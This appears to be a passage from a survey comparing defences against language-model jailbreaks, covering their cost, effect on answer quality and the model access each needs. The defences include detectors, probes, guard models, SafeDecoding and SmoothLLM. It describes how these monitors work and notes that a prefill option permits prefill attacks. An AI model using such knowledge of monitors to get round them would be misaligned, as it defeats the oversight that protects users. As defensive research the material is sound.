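A detector does not change the answers it passes, so it can reduce quality only by refusing. Defences that alter the prompt, the token probabilities or the activations can also make the answers themselves worse. SmoothLLM, for example, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared several defences on grade-school mathematics problems and on 800 varied instructions, with GPT-4.1 rating the answers from 1 to 5. They timed only the detectors. The figures are for Qwen2.5 7B.

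| Defence | Mathematics accuracy | Average rating | Added time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 4.64 | – |
| SafeProbing | 0.81 | 4.63 | 2.58 s (48%) |
| Asking the model | 0.81 | 4.51 | 1.60 s (30%) |
| Backtranslation | 0.81 | 4.48 | 6.34 s (119%) |
| RobustAligned | 0.31 | 3.25 | 38.05 s (718%) |
| SafeDecoding | 0.87 | 4.61 | – |
| SmoothLLM | 0.42 | 4.25 | – |

SafeProbing had almost no effect on quality. SafeDecoding raised Qwen's mathematics score but lowered Mistral's from 0.49 to 0.42. SmoothLLM did the most damage among the defences that rewrite or reweight text, perhaps because a random change to a number can make a mathematics problem unsolvable. It cut Mistral's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.15 in this test, but only from 0.55 to 0.44 in the comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. They also found that SmoothLLM raised delay and energy use by more than 400 per cent on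 Llama 3.1 8B.

The SafeProbing paper says its method adds less delay than the other detectors. This is true if the method checks 5 per cent of the generation steps, which adds 0.64 seconds (12 per cent). The main results use 20 per cent of steps, and at that setting simply asking the model is faster.

Any-Depth Alignment's header probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly the time needed to generate one token, however long the answer is. An external guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer and uses 938 megabytes of memory, compared with 2 to 3 megabytes for the probe.

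The advantage depends on how often the operator checks. With a check every 25 tokens, a 10,000-token answer needs 400 header checks, which take 10 seconds in total and add about 4 per cent to the generation time. A guard model takes half a second to read the finished answer once, but would need about 100 seconds to reread the answer from the beginning at each of the 400 points. It can avoid most of that rereading by storing its attention data, as the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* do.

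A probe that reads activations without inserting any text costs even less to run. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Anthropic's two-stage system still needs a separate classifier for some traffic, but it uses 3.5 per cent as much computing as the earlier design. If the earlier design adds the 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model that the 2025 paper reports, the new one adds less than 1 per cent.

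### Access to the model

The defences need different kinds of access, and this may decide the choice before accuracy or speed does.

| Defence | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities, and weights to train the expert | A second model for two tokens |
| SafeProbing, untrained | Probability of a chosen phrase at any point in the answer | Short checks at 5 to 20 per cent of steps |
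| Header, rethinking | Permission to insert an assistant header | Up to 20 tokens per check |
| Header, linear probe | Activations during the answer | About one token per check |
| SALO | Activations for the whole prompt | One pass of a small network |
| AlphaSteer | Permission to read and change activations | A small calculation on the activations |
| External guard model | Text only | A second model |

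A company that runs its own model or an open one can use any of these defences. A business that builds a product on another company's model usually gets only text and perhaps a few token probabilities. SafeProbing may not work for such a business, because the service may not return the probability of "illegal" when the word is not among the most likely tokens.

Such an operator can still run an external guard model on the request and the answer. A guard about as capable as the main model could double the cost, according to Kramár and colleagues, but a smaller one is often enough to catch stored jailbreaks. Asking the main model to judge its own answer needs no second model, but it had the highest XSTest false-alarm rate in the Any-Depth Alignment test. Rethinking raised fewer false alarms and worked through Claude Sonnet 4's public interface, but only because callers could write part of the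 model's side of the conversation. This also makes prefill attacks possible, so a provider that removes the option for safety also stops its customers from using this defence.
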